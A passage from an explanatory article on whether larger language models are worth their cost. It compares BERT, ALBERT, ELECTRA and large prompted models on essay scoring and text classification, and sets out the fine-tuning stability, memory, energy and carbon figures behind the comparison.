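Rodriguez and colleagues found that BERT-large did about as well as BERT-base, so they used the smaller model. They also tried keeping only the first three of BERT-base's 12 layers, which lowered kappa on the development essays by 0.6 percent on average. When they also removed very common words from the essays, the three-layer version did slightly better than the full model. This is more direct evidence about the effect of size than the comparison with ALBERT or ELECTRA, because the models share their design and pretraining and differ mainly in depth.

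Transformers were not clearly necessary for this task. A 2017 system that combined a recurrent network with attention averaged 0.764, slightly above every individual small transformer in the 2021 study. Because so many kinds of model get nearly the same score on this dataset, it is a poor test of whether larger models are better.

The two systems that did clearly better both improved BERT-base without making it much larger. Yang and colleagues added a second loss that trains the model to rank the essays in a batch, which raised the average from 0.768 to 0.794. Uto and colleagues gave the final layer 25 extra measurements of each essay, such as length, spelling errors and scores from several readability formulas. This raised their average from 0.711 to 0.801 and added only one weight per measurement. Both methods should also work with a small encoder, and Ormerod and colleagues suggested trying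 them, but their ensembles used neither.

All of these models except Reformer and the weakest versions of BERT come close to or exceed 0.754, the average agreement between the two human raters. They may still score less well than a person. Uto (2026) points out in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that a model has an easier target, since the final score it predicts usually combines two ratings and so contains less error than either.

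Suppose that real differences between essays account for three quarters of the variance in one rater's scores, and the rater's errors for the rest. Two such raters agree with a kappa of about 0.75. Averaging their scores halves the variance due to error, so real differences now account for 6/7 of the total. A third rater of the same quality would agree with this average at about √(3/4 × 6/7) = 0.80, and a perfect judge at √(6/7) = 0.93. Uto's estimates for the ASAP essays are very close to this example, at 0.805 for another human rater and 0.926 for a perfect judge. On that scale, ALBERT-base does better than a human rater on prompts 1, 7 and 8 and about as well on prompt 5, but worse on the other four, by as much as 0.18 on prompt 2. (The comparison is approximate, because Uto combined the two ratings a little differently for some prompts.)

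### Longer essays and models that can read them

By 2025, the original essays no longer distinguished good models from better ones. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (Ormerod and Kehat, 2025) used ASAP 2.0 instead, which has 17,307 training essays and 7,421 test essays, many of them too long for BERT. The paper compared models that can read a whole essay with DeBERTa, which saw only the first 512 tokens.

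| Model | Parameters | Longest input (tokens) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 149 million | 4,000 | 0.798 |
| Mamba | 130 million | 8,000 | 0.797 |
| Llama | 8 billion | 8,000 | 0.792 |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | 8,000 | 0.790 |
| DeBERTa | 183 million | 512 | 0.790 |
| XLNet | 110 million | 8,000 | 0.784 |
| Two human raters | | | 0.745 |

Reading the whole essay improved the score by 0.008 at most, and XLNet did worse than DeBERTa despite its longer input. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did no better than Mamba, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters. But the researchers trained Llama differently, adjusting only small additions to its compressed weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

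Ormerod and Kehat still recommend giving the model the whole essay, for the sake of validity. Scoring guides usually include organisation, which a model can't assess without the ending. Such a model may still predict the score well because good writers tend to write well throughout, but a student whose essay becomes disorganised on the last page would get too high a mark. Average agreement over thousands of essays can easily hide this problem.

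### Large language models as graders

A large language model can score an essay from written instructions, without training on scored examples. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays and the official scoring guide to 18 open-weight models with 21 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, agreed best with the human scores, with a kappa of 0.604. Gemma 4, with 31 billion, reached 0.578, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 0.472, the same as a version less than a fifth its size. Larger models tended to agree somewhat better with the human scores, but the correlation was weak (0.37) and not statistically significant.

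All of these scores are far below the 0.797 of the 130-million-parameter Mamba, which had the advantage of training on thousands of scored essays. The large models' main weakness was that they scored the best and worst essays too close to the middle of the scale. They gave 97 percent of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while human raters gave those scores to 85 percent. The large models also gave less credit for length than human raters do.

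To correct this, Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each score level should begin. A formula based only on word count then reached 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models. Combining length with the average score of the three best models gave 0.758. A high kappa on these essays may therefore depend heavily on length, which is a reason for caution about all the results on this dataset. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to decide real grades, since students could raise their marks by padding their essays.

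Newer proprietary models may not need the correction. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.748 without it, about the level of agreement between human raters. But Rangel and Davalos tested it on only 50 essays, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

Large models score essays much better after training for the task, although the largest is not always the best. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) describes an experiment with 480 essays in which a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on the original ASAP essays, with a reward that fell as the model's score moved away from the human one. The model reached 0.803, the best result among the large language models they compared. That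 is 0.021 above the larger ensemble of 2021 and almost the same as BERT-base with 25 extra measurements. Uto lists 0.817 for NPCR, a 2022 system that learns by comparing pairs of essays.

Jin and colleagues trained one model for all eight prompts, which in their tests lowered kappa by no more than 0.005 compared with separate models. If the same holds for BERT, a school could keep one copy instead of eight, and ALBERT's storage advantage would matter much less. Their model also writes feedback before scoring an essay, and a second reward, based on a checklist, kept the feedback from getting worse as the scores improved. An encoder such as ELECTRA-Small can't write feedback on its own, so a teacher who wants comments as well as marks has a reason to use the larger model even if its scores are no better.

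## Small training sets: when a small model is enough

A model with many parameters can fit a few examples in many different ways, and most of those fits fail on new data. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through ten noisy measurements and still be far from the true values between them. This is called overfitting, and the usual advice is to use fewer parameters when data is scarce. Ormerod and colleagues similarly suggested that small encoders might suit a dataset of a few hundred student essays.

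Devlin and colleagues got better results from larger BERT models even on tasks about as small as RTE, the GLUE inference task with about 2,500 training examples. BERT-large has some 130,000 parameters for each of those examples, so the advice, taken literally, would rule out fine-tuning it on such a task. Pretraining probably explains why the larger models still did better. A model trained from scratch has to learn everything from the labelled examples, whereas a pretrained one starts with weights that already represent English well, and fine-tuning changes them in a few hundred small steps.

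In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested for overfitting. They trained BERT-large on RTE for 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three, by which point it had practically memorised the training set. Accuracy on unseen examples did not fall, even in runs where the training loss reached 0.00001.

### Failed runs and a missing correction

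Large models had trouble with small training sets. When researchers fine-tuned BERT-large several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, some runs worked well and others did about as well as chance. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, found that 48 percent of their runs on RTE, a task with two possible answers, finished below 55 percent accuracy. BERT-base did not have this problem, so BERT-large seemed too big for the data.

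Both groups traced most of the failures to the training procedure instead. In the failed runs that Mosbach and colleagues examined, the training loss stayed at about 0.69, no better than guessing at random between two labels. These models had not learned their training examples, so they were not overfitting. The gradients, which determine how much each weight changes, had almost vanished in the lower layers.

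One cause was a missing line in the optimizer. Adam, the standard optimizer, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and both start at zero, so they are too small at first. The original algorithm corrects for this by multiplying the size of step t by:

√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

Devlin and colleagues left out Adam's bias correction, and widely used software copied the omission. Without the correction, the first step is about 3 times the intended size, the tenth is 6.5 times and the thousandth is still 1.3 times. This matters little on a large dataset, where most steps come later. But three passes through RTE in batches of 16 take fewer than 500 steps, so every step is too large. Zhang and colleagues list the ALBERT and ELECTRA papers among those that used the uncorrected version, which is a reason not to read too much into small differences on the smallest GLUE tasks.

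The other cause of failed runs was stopping training too early. Mosbach and colleagues cut the training sets for three tasks to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds per task. After three passes through the reduced data, many more runs failed than with the full data. When they trained for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, only one of the 75 runs failed, though accuracy was still lower than with all the data.

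The recommended recipe restores the correction and trains for 20 passes over the data. The table gives average and best scores over 25 runs. The RTE score is accuracy. The MRPC (paraphrases) score is F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The CoLA (grammar) score is a correlation that is zero for guessing.

| Task | Training examples | Old recipe, average | Old recipe, best | New recipe, average | New recipe, best |
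|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,491 | 50.9 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 3,669 | 84.0 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 45.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

The averages rose far more than the best scores, so BERT-large could already do these tasks, but the old recipe often failed to train it to do them. Zhang and colleagues got a similar improvement on MNLI with 1,000 examples. Training for longer raised accuracy from 52.2 to 67.5 percent. Resetting the top layers to random values, on the theory that they are too specialised for pretraining, gave 66.4 percent, and doing both gave 68.8 percent.

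### ALBERT against GPT-3 with 32 examples

Ordinary fine-tuning is also difficult with only a few dozen labels, because it adds an output layer that starts out random. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) avoided this problem with pattern-exploiting training (PET), which rephrases each task as a fill-in-the-blank question that a masked language model can already answer.

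For a yes-or-no question about a passage, the input might be "The Nile flows north. Question: does the Nile flow south? Answer: ___." The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for the blank, but PET uses only the scores s for "yes" and "no":

p(no) = e^s(no) / (e^s(yes) + e^s(no))

With scores of 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", the probability of "no" is 0.88. Training then adjusts the whole model to make the right answer more probable. The wording of the question can matter a lot, and 32 examples are too few to find the best one, so PET combines several:

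1. It fine-tunes three models for each wording on the 32 labelled examples.
2. These models together assign probabilities to the possible answers for up to 20,000 unlabelled examples. Wordings that did better on the training examples before fine-tuning get more weight.
3. An ordinary classifier trains on those probabilities, as in distillation.

A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several generations of models, each with a larger training set. Schick and Schütze used the widest ALBERT, which has 223 million parameters by their count, and compared it with GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. GPT-3 received 32 examples in its prompt, or as many as fitted. These are some of the test scores:

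| Task | GPT-3 | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| RTE (inference) | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| ReCoRD (missing names in a news story) | 90.2 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| WiC (same or different word sense) | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 |

All three systems scored at about chance on WiC. An 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the full training sets averaged 89.3, so training on 32 examples did not match training on thousands.

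GPT-3 has 785 times as many parameters as this ALBERT but needs only about 70 times as many multiplications per token, because ALBERT reuses one layer and so computes as much as a model with 2.4 billion separate parameters. Schick and Schütze also fine-tuned ALBERT on the 32 examples and gave it thousands of unlabelled texts from the task, whereas the large GPT-3 was not fine-tuned. The unlabelled texts were probably not decisive, since they report similar results without them. A version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters averaged 56.2 on the development set, compared with 74.1 for PET, which suggests that prompting in 2020 depended on size far more than fine-tuning did.

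Results like these can also depend on more labels than the reported number. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho objected that researchers often chose their prompts and training settings by testing them on many held-out labelled examples. They found that choosing with only the few training examples was barely better than choosing at random, and much worse than choosing with held-out data. Schick and Schütze took their settings from their own earlier work instead of tuning them on a development set. But they picked ALBERT because it was the best masked model on SuperGLUE with the full training sets, a ranking that took thousands of labels to establish.

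### Trained small models against prompted large ones

Anyone with a lot of text to classify now has a practical choice between fine-tuning an encoder and prompting a large model. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared the two on the Global Terrorism Database, where the task is to assign each incident to one or more of nine types, such as bombing or hijacking. The fine-tuned models were trained on 170,623 labelled incidents. The prompted models received a list of the types and a description of the incident, without examples. All the models classified the same 2,000 later incidents.

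| Model | Parameters | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT, pretrained on texts about conflict | 110 million | Fine-tuned | 79.7% |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | Fine-tuned | 75.8% |
| ConflLlama, a version of Llama | 8 billion | Fine-tuned | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | undisclosed | Prompted | 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | undisclosed | Prompted | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | Prompted | 56.5% |
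| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | Prompted | 51.9% |

Some of the gap comes from the labels. Gemini matched ModernBERT on bombings, with an F1 of 0.95. On incidents that the database lists as "unknown", the three commercial models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the two encoders scored above 0.6. About a tenth of the incidents are in this category, and without examples of the human coders' decisions, a model can hardly predict when they used it.

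In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) ran a similar comparison on four standard datasets. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa (a better-trained BERT) were trained on the full training sets, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were prompted with and without examples. The scores are F1 averaged over the categories, for the best model of each kind.

| Dataset | Training examples | Best encoder | Best prompted model |
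|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of short phrases) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News (four topics) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of subject) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

The large models did best where the categories need no explaining, such as positive film reviews. Whether a story about a software company counts as business or technology is a matter of convention, and the encoders had 120,000 examples to learn it from.

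A million classifications cost between $5 and $33 with an encoder and between $192 and $2,702 with a prompted model, at January 2026 prices. The encoders, which ran on ordinary processors, were usually faster too, but on the long IMDB reviews RoBERTa typically took 622 milliseconds to respond, while GPT-4o took 345.

These prices leave out the labels, which can be the largest expense. At Walmart, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, sorted survey answers into 16 topics. RoBERTa, trained on 21,000 labelled answers, reached an F1 of 96, compared with 79 to 83 for GPT-3.5. They put the cost of the labelling at $11,000. GPT-3.5 classified 10,000 answers for $16, so it could have handled nearly 7 million for the same money, or about 23 million with 20 answers per request. A company with less text than that would spend more on RoBERTa than on GPT-3.5, in return for higher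 accuracy. The best system sent GPT-3.5 only the answers on which RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5, which raised F1 to 97.5 for 4.4 percent of what GPT-3.5 alone would have cost.

### What happens when both models train

Apart from ConflLlama, the large models in these comparisons had no training on the task, so the results mix the effect of size with the effect of fine-tuning. Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, show how much this can matter. They built a 680-million-parameter system from two encoders, one of them frozen, that sorts news into whatever categories the user supplies. They compared it with a Llama of about a billion parameters, first prompted and then fine-tuned on the same data. Here are four of their eight datasets, with accuracy in percent:

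| Dataset | Encoder system | Llama, prompted | Llama, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (not in the training data) | 63.2 | 32.1 | 68.7 |
| MN-DS (not in the training data) | 37.7 | 13.0 | 52.5 |
| BBC | 94.6 | 55.7 | 97.9 |
| New York Times | 79.5 | 13.7 | 87.4 |

Llama did worse than the encoder on all eight datasets when prompted, and better on all eight after fine-tuning. But one training pass through the data took the encoder only 0.6 percent as long as it took Llama, not counting a one-time run of the frozen encoder. The two systems are fairly close in size, so the comparison is better evidence about fine-tuning than about scale.

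Meher's fine-tuned models differ more in size, and which one scores higher depends on how common a category is. On bombings, with 83,710 training examples, ModernBERT had an F1 of 0.95 and the 8-billion-parameter ConflLlama 0.91. On hijackings, with only 613, ModernBERT fell to 0.37 and ConflLlama to 0.63. The larger model did better with few examples, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the overfitting argument. But ConfliBERT, the smallest of the three, scored 0.70 on hijackings, apparently because pretraining on the right kind of text made up for its small size and the lack of examples.

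#### How many labels does the small model need?

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) tested how much training data a small model needs to outperform a larger one. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on growing samples from eight datasets, repeating each experiment 100 times. They compared these with larger models that were given only a prompt, given a prompt with examples, or instruction-tuned, which means fine-tuned on the task written out as instructions. The table shows how many labeled examples the best small model needed before its average score passed that of the best larger model.

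| Dataset | Prompt only | Prompt with examples | Larger model also tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS (7 kinds of request) | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of subject) | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| TREC (6 kinds of question) | 30 | 250 | 200 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 40 | 300 | 2,500 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 350 | 375 | 750 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 350 | 500 | 1,800 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 4,250 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
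| SST-2 (sentiment) | 350 | 9,000 | 20,000 |

The average of 100 labels in the subtitle of Pecher and colleagues' paper pools all the models, including weak ones. Against the best large model with examples in its prompt, the median in this table is about 340 labels and the mean about 1,900. Anyone planning a project should also allow for the chance that a single fine-tuning run may turn out badly. To be ahead even after an unlucky run, the small models needed two to three times as many labels on average, and on some datasets they never got that far. On SNIPS, for instance, all 15,000 labels were not enough for a dependable lead over a prompt with examples.

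The last column is the fairest test of size because both models are trained on the task. On most datasets, the small model needed more labels to beat a tuned larger model than a prompted one, and the tuned larger models did nearly as well with 10 labels as with the full dataset. A larger model can therefore make up for a shortage of labels. With enough labels, the small model caught up on all eight datasets, although its lead on SST-2, CoLA, AG News and SNIPS was never large enough to be reliable.

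These thresholds are probably all too low for the models of December 2026. Pecher and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and several older models, with a prompt they had optimised for only one of them. The 2026 papers also used large models that are no longer current. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were already old, the newest of the others date from late 2025, and Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash are the cheaper models in their families. Better models should raise the number of labels a small model needs, except where the categories depend on conventions that the prompt doesn't explain.

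### Pretraining on a few million words

The small models discussed so far were all pretrained on a large body of text. The case for fewer parameters might be stronger when that text is also scarce. *Exploring Transformers as Compact, Data-efficient Language Models* (Fields and Kennington, 2023) pretrained ELECTRA-Small on 5 million words, roughly what an American child hears before starting to speak. With its normal 13.7 million parameters it averaged 73.6 on GLUE, and a version with 5.7 million averaged 72.2. The publicly released ELECTRA-Small, which trained for longer on billions of words, scored 80.1.

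Much of the network was unnecessary with so little text. Narrowing the inside of the feed-forward parts from 1,024 numbers to 64 left the score at 73.7, and removing four of the 12 layers gave 74.0. Cutting the vocabulary vectors from 128 numbers to 32 lowered the score to 69.5. None of the smaller versions beat the full-sized model by more than 0.4 points, so the full-sized model showed little sign of overfitting.

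BabyLM is a recurring contest for pretraining language models on small datasets. Its smallest track allows at most 10 million words, and the tests include BLiMP, in which a model must prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. For the 2026 contest, *Looped GPT-BERT* (Fan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trained a looped transformer with four layers and 12.2 million parameters on 7.48 million words, using a mixture of masked and next-token prediction. It varied the number of passes through those layers and compared the results with a model that has 12 separate layers and 29.9 million parameters.

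| Layers | BLiMP | Keeping track of objects in a story | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate | 70.5 | 22.9 | 58 ms |
| 4, run once | 65.1 | 17.4 | not measured |
| 4, run 3 times | 71.2 | 16.5 | 55 ms |
| 4, run 6 times | 70.5 | 28.7 | 108 ms |
| 4, run 12 times | 71.2 | 15.8 | 212 ms |

With three passes, the looped model matched the separate layers on grammar in about the same time and with 40 percent of the parameters. The tracking scores vary too much to rank the models, and Fan and colleagues trained each one only once. With a different mixture of the two training tasks, however, the separate layers scored 38.7 on tracking and no looped version scored above 17.5, so sharing layers probably hurts tracking.

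Fan and colleagues entered the 12-pass version in the contest. The official GPT-2 baseline has ten times as many parameters, but the 12-pass version beat it on BLiMP (71.2 against 65.2). Its overall average was lower than the baseline's (35.4 against 37.4). The 12-pass version was no better at grammar than the three-pass version and took almost four times as long to run.

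## What large models cost in memory, electricity and carbon

The looped models of Fan and colleagues show that parameter count is a poor guide to running time. It is a better guide to memory, but it accounts for only part of the memory a model needs.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

In the 16-bit format that developers commonly use, a parameter takes up two bytes. Training it takes about 16. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, break this down for the Adam optimizer:

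- 2 bytes for the parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, which the optimizer needs for accurate updates
- 8 bytes for Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count of 16 bytes per parameter. It gives 5.3 GB for BERT-large (334 million parameters) and 0.3 GB for ALBERT-large (18 million).

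Activations take up memory in addition to the four items above. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate 24 GB for those four items and about 60 GB for activations, with a batch of 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Activation memory is roughly proportional to the number of layers, their width and the number of tokens, so scaling the 60 GB down to BERT-large's shape gives about 10 GB for 32 texts of 512 tokens. ALBERT-large needs the same amount, since sharing layers does not reduce activations.

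| Training memory | BERT-large | ALBERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, gradients and optimizer | 5.3 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Activations for 32 texts (estimate) | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| Total | 15 GB | 10 GB |

Sharing removes 95 percent of the first row but only a third of the total. It saves a far larger fraction of the total when batches are small. With one text at a time, the activations shrink to 0.3 GB, and sharing cuts the total from 5.6 to 0.6 GB.

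Activation checkpointing would cut the memory for GPT-2's activations from 60 GB to about 8 GB, but would require a third more computation. In very large models, the parameters, gradients and optimizer states take up most of the memory. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.6 terabytes for them, compared with about 60 GB for checkpointed activations.

Rajbhandari and colleagues also introduced ZeRO, a method that reduces the memory each chip needs. When many chips train one model on different texts, each chip ordinarily stores all 16 bytes for every parameter. ZeRO gives each chip only a slice of this data and fetches the rest when a layer needs it. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, this cuts the memory per chip from 120 GB to 1.9 GB but increases communication by 50 percent. By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion parameters would fit on 1,024 GPUs, but training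 it would take more than a year.

Spreading models over many chips weakened one of the original reasons for ALBERT. Lan and colleagues had cited memory limits as an obstacle to larger models, and anyone with enough chips could now overcome those limits without sharing weights. Computation became the tighter limit, and sharing weights doesn't reduce it. But someone with a single GPU still benefits from ALBERT's small size.

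### The memory that text generation needs

A model in use needs no gradients or optimizer, so GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB instead of the 2.8 terabytes that the 16-byte rule gives for training. But a decoder also needs room for its key-value cache. With one key and one value per token in each layer, and two bytes per number, the cache for n tokens, L layers and vectors of length d takes up:

cache = 2 · L · d · n · 2 bytes

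GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of length 12,288, so its key-value cache takes up 4.7 MB per token, or 9.7 GB for its full context of 2,048 tokens. A service that handles 36 full-length conversations at once needs as much memory for their caches as for the model.

If GPT-3 had ALBERT's design, with one layer run 96 times, its weights would shrink to about 5 GB, including the vocabulary table. As with Ouro, though, looping would not shrink the cache, so a single long conversation would still take up 9.7 GB, more than the model itself. This is why DeepSeek and Moonshot AI shrank the cache, so that long inputs would need less memory.

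### Why the ranking depends on the measure

The number of operations a model performs can vary independently of its number of parameters. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani and colleagues show this with a vision transformer run with image patches of different sizes. Smaller patches mean more tokens, and so more operations, while the layers stay the same.

| Patch width | Tokens | Parameters | Operations | Time per image |
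|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 785 | 86.5 million | 78.5 billion | 7.17 ms |
| 16 pixels | 197 | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 1.30 ms |
| 32 pixels | 50 | 88.2 million | 4.4 billion | 0.39 ms |

The model with the most parameters is the fastest, by a factor of 18. (The extra parameters are in the matrix that turns a patch into a vector, which has to be larger for larger patches.)

Here running time closely follows the number of operations, except when the shape of the network changes. A vision transformer with 48 layers had about as many parameters and operations as a wider, shallower one, and looked like the better choice by both measures. But it had no clear advantage in running time, because a chip can do the work inside a wide layer in parallel but must finish one layer before starting the next. MobileBERT's speed-up at an unchanged operation count and ALBERT-large's faster training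 are other examples.

Holding one measure equal can therefore put one model at a disadvantage. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of ByT5, which reads text byte by byte and so needs almost no vocabulary table. Its designers used the saved parameters to add layers, so that its size matched an ordinary model's. The "same-sized" model was much slower, because a layer takes far more computation than looking up a row in a table. Matching the number of operations can also mislead. In one comparison that did so, the researchers shrank BERT to 20 million parameters and six layers and compared it with a 425-million-parameter model with 40 layers.

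Dehghani and colleagues also object to a claim often made for efficient models, that a new method does almost as well as an old one with far less training, because the old method's settings may never have been tuned for short training. When developers lowered an image model's learning rate early, it reached a good score sooner than the same model on a long schedule, but its final score was worse. ELECTRA's comparison with BERT at equal computation avoids part of this problem, since both models had the same budget from the start.

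### Many parameters, little work per token

Unlike ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. A small router sends each token to only one or a few of a layer's many feed-forward parts, called experts.

A layer of BERT-base has 2.4 million parameters in attention and 4.7 million in its feed-forward part and, as in any dense model, uses all of them for every token. If the feed-forward part were replaced with 64 experts of the same size, with one used per token, the layer would have 304 million parameters but would use only 7.1 million of them for each token, apart from the router.

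Google's GShard translation model is good evidence that the idle parameters help. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that GShard, with about 600 billion parameters, scored an average of 7.4 BLEU points higher over 100 languages than a dense model with 2.3 billion. The dense model took about ten times as much computation to train.

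A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, about 3 percent, but a company running it has to store them all, which would take 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. The speed-up is also smaller than the operation count implies, because routing takes time and the tokens in a batch go to different experts. A mixture of experts therefore suits a data centre with many chips and users, while shared layers are better suited to a phone, which has little memory and one user.

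### From operations to carbon

Patterson and colleagues estimate the electricity and carbon of a training run with two formulas:

energy (kWh) = hours × number of chips × average power per chip (kW) × overhead

carbon (kg) = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity (kg per kWh)

The overhead, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity divided by what its computers use. A value of 1.10 means that cooling and other equipment add 10 percent. Power per chip includes a share of the memory, fans and host computer. For GPT-3 the calculation goes like this:

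1. Training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Each chip performed 24.6 trillion a second, a fifth of its theoretical maximum, so 10,000 chips would need 14.8 days, or about 355 hours.
2. The energy is 355 × 10,000 × 0.33 × 1.10, or about 1.29 million kWh.
3. At 0.429 kg per kWh, that makes about 552 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, a unit that includes other greenhouse gases according to their warming effect.

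Training the model emitted about as much carbon as a passenger jet does in three round trips between San Francisco and New York. The number of chips came from a press release, but it doesn't affect the emissions estimate, since a tenth as many chips would have run ten times as long. The carbon intensity of the electricity matters more, and Patterson and colleagues had to use the US average.

Their figures for five models show how little a parameter count reveals about training energy. The last column divides the energy by the operations.

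| Model | Parameters | Operations (× 10²²) | Energy (MWh) | MWh per 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 619 billion | 1.3 | 24 | 18 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 4.1 | 86 | 21 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 billion | 8.2 | 179 | 22 |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 11.2 | 232 | 21 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 31.4 | 1,287 | 41 |

Meena, a chatbot, has the fewest parameters but used more energy than any other model in the table except GPT-3. The number of operations is a much better guide to energy use than the number of parameters. The first four models ran on the same kind of Google chip and used nearly the same energy per operation, while GPT-3 ran on Nvidia chips and used about twice as much per operation. The models were built for different purposes, so the table can't show which gave the most value for the energy it used.

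### The search that did not emit 284 tonnes

The best-known estimate of AI's carbon emissions is older and uses almost the same formula. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) assumed that training BERT-base took 64 GPUs, which together with their host computers drew 12 kW for 79 hours. Multiplying by 1.58 for data-centre overhead gives 1,507 kWh and 652 kg of CO₂ equivalent, which they compared to a flight across America.

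Strubell and colleagues also estimated the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which software tries out thousands of network designs. Google researchers had used one to find the Evolved Transformer, an improved design for translation. The estimate was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about five times what an average car emits over its lifetime, including fuel. The popular press then reported this as the emissions from training one model. In the same table, the estimate for training a large translation transformer once was 192 pounds.

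Patterson and colleagues, whose team included the people who had run the search, found that the original estimate of its emissions was 88 times too high. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that every candidate was a full-size transformer, but the search used a smaller stand-in that took 2.3 times less computation per step, with batches an eighth as large. Correcting for both lowers the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes. The search also ran on Google's own chips, which did 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy as the GPUs in the estimate, and in a data centre with an overhead of 1.10. Accounting for both differences lowers the estimate further, to 3.2 tonnes.

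Only the factor of 18.7 is a mistake. Strubell and colleagues set out to calculate what the search would emit on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, and the corrected figure for that is 15.2 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the details needed for a better estimate were scattered through the search paper. They also note that a search needs to be done only once and that others can reuse its result. They estimate that training Meena with the Evolved Transformer instead of an ordinary Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times the emissions of the search.

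The correction does not affect Strubell and colleagues' count of the training runs behind one of their own projects, a system for analysing sentence structure. They found 4,789 runs in six months of logs. These took 239,942 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for a single model. Published figures for training usually cover only the final run. The ratio of total computation to final-run computation is probably much smaller for the largest models, since nobody can afford to train them thousands of times. Patterson and colleagues cite one project in which the exploratory runs took about as much computation as the final training.

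Choosing a better model is often the smallest part of reducing emissions. Patterson and colleagues compared a large transformer on GPUs in an average data centre with the Evolved Transformer on Google's chips in Iowa. The second reached the same accuracy with 57 times lower emissions:

| Change | Emissions fall by a factor of |
|---|---|
| More efficient data centre | 1.4 |
| Evolved Transformer, with 37 percent fewer parameters | 1.2 |
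| Google's chips instead of GPUs | 6.2 |
| Cleaner electricity | 5.4 |

The last factor depends on crediting Google for wind power it buys on the local grid. But even without that factor, the hardware and the data centre mattered much more than the smaller model. A comparison of two models' carbon emissions should therefore assume the same chips and location for both.

### What a single answer takes

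Training happens once, while a popular model may answer billions of requests. Nvidia estimated in 2019 that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work was inference, meaning the use of trained models. Patterson and colleagues point out that if training takes 10 percent of a model's lifetime energy and use takes 90 percent, doubling the training energy to save 20 percent in use would still lower the total. It would fall by 8 percent.

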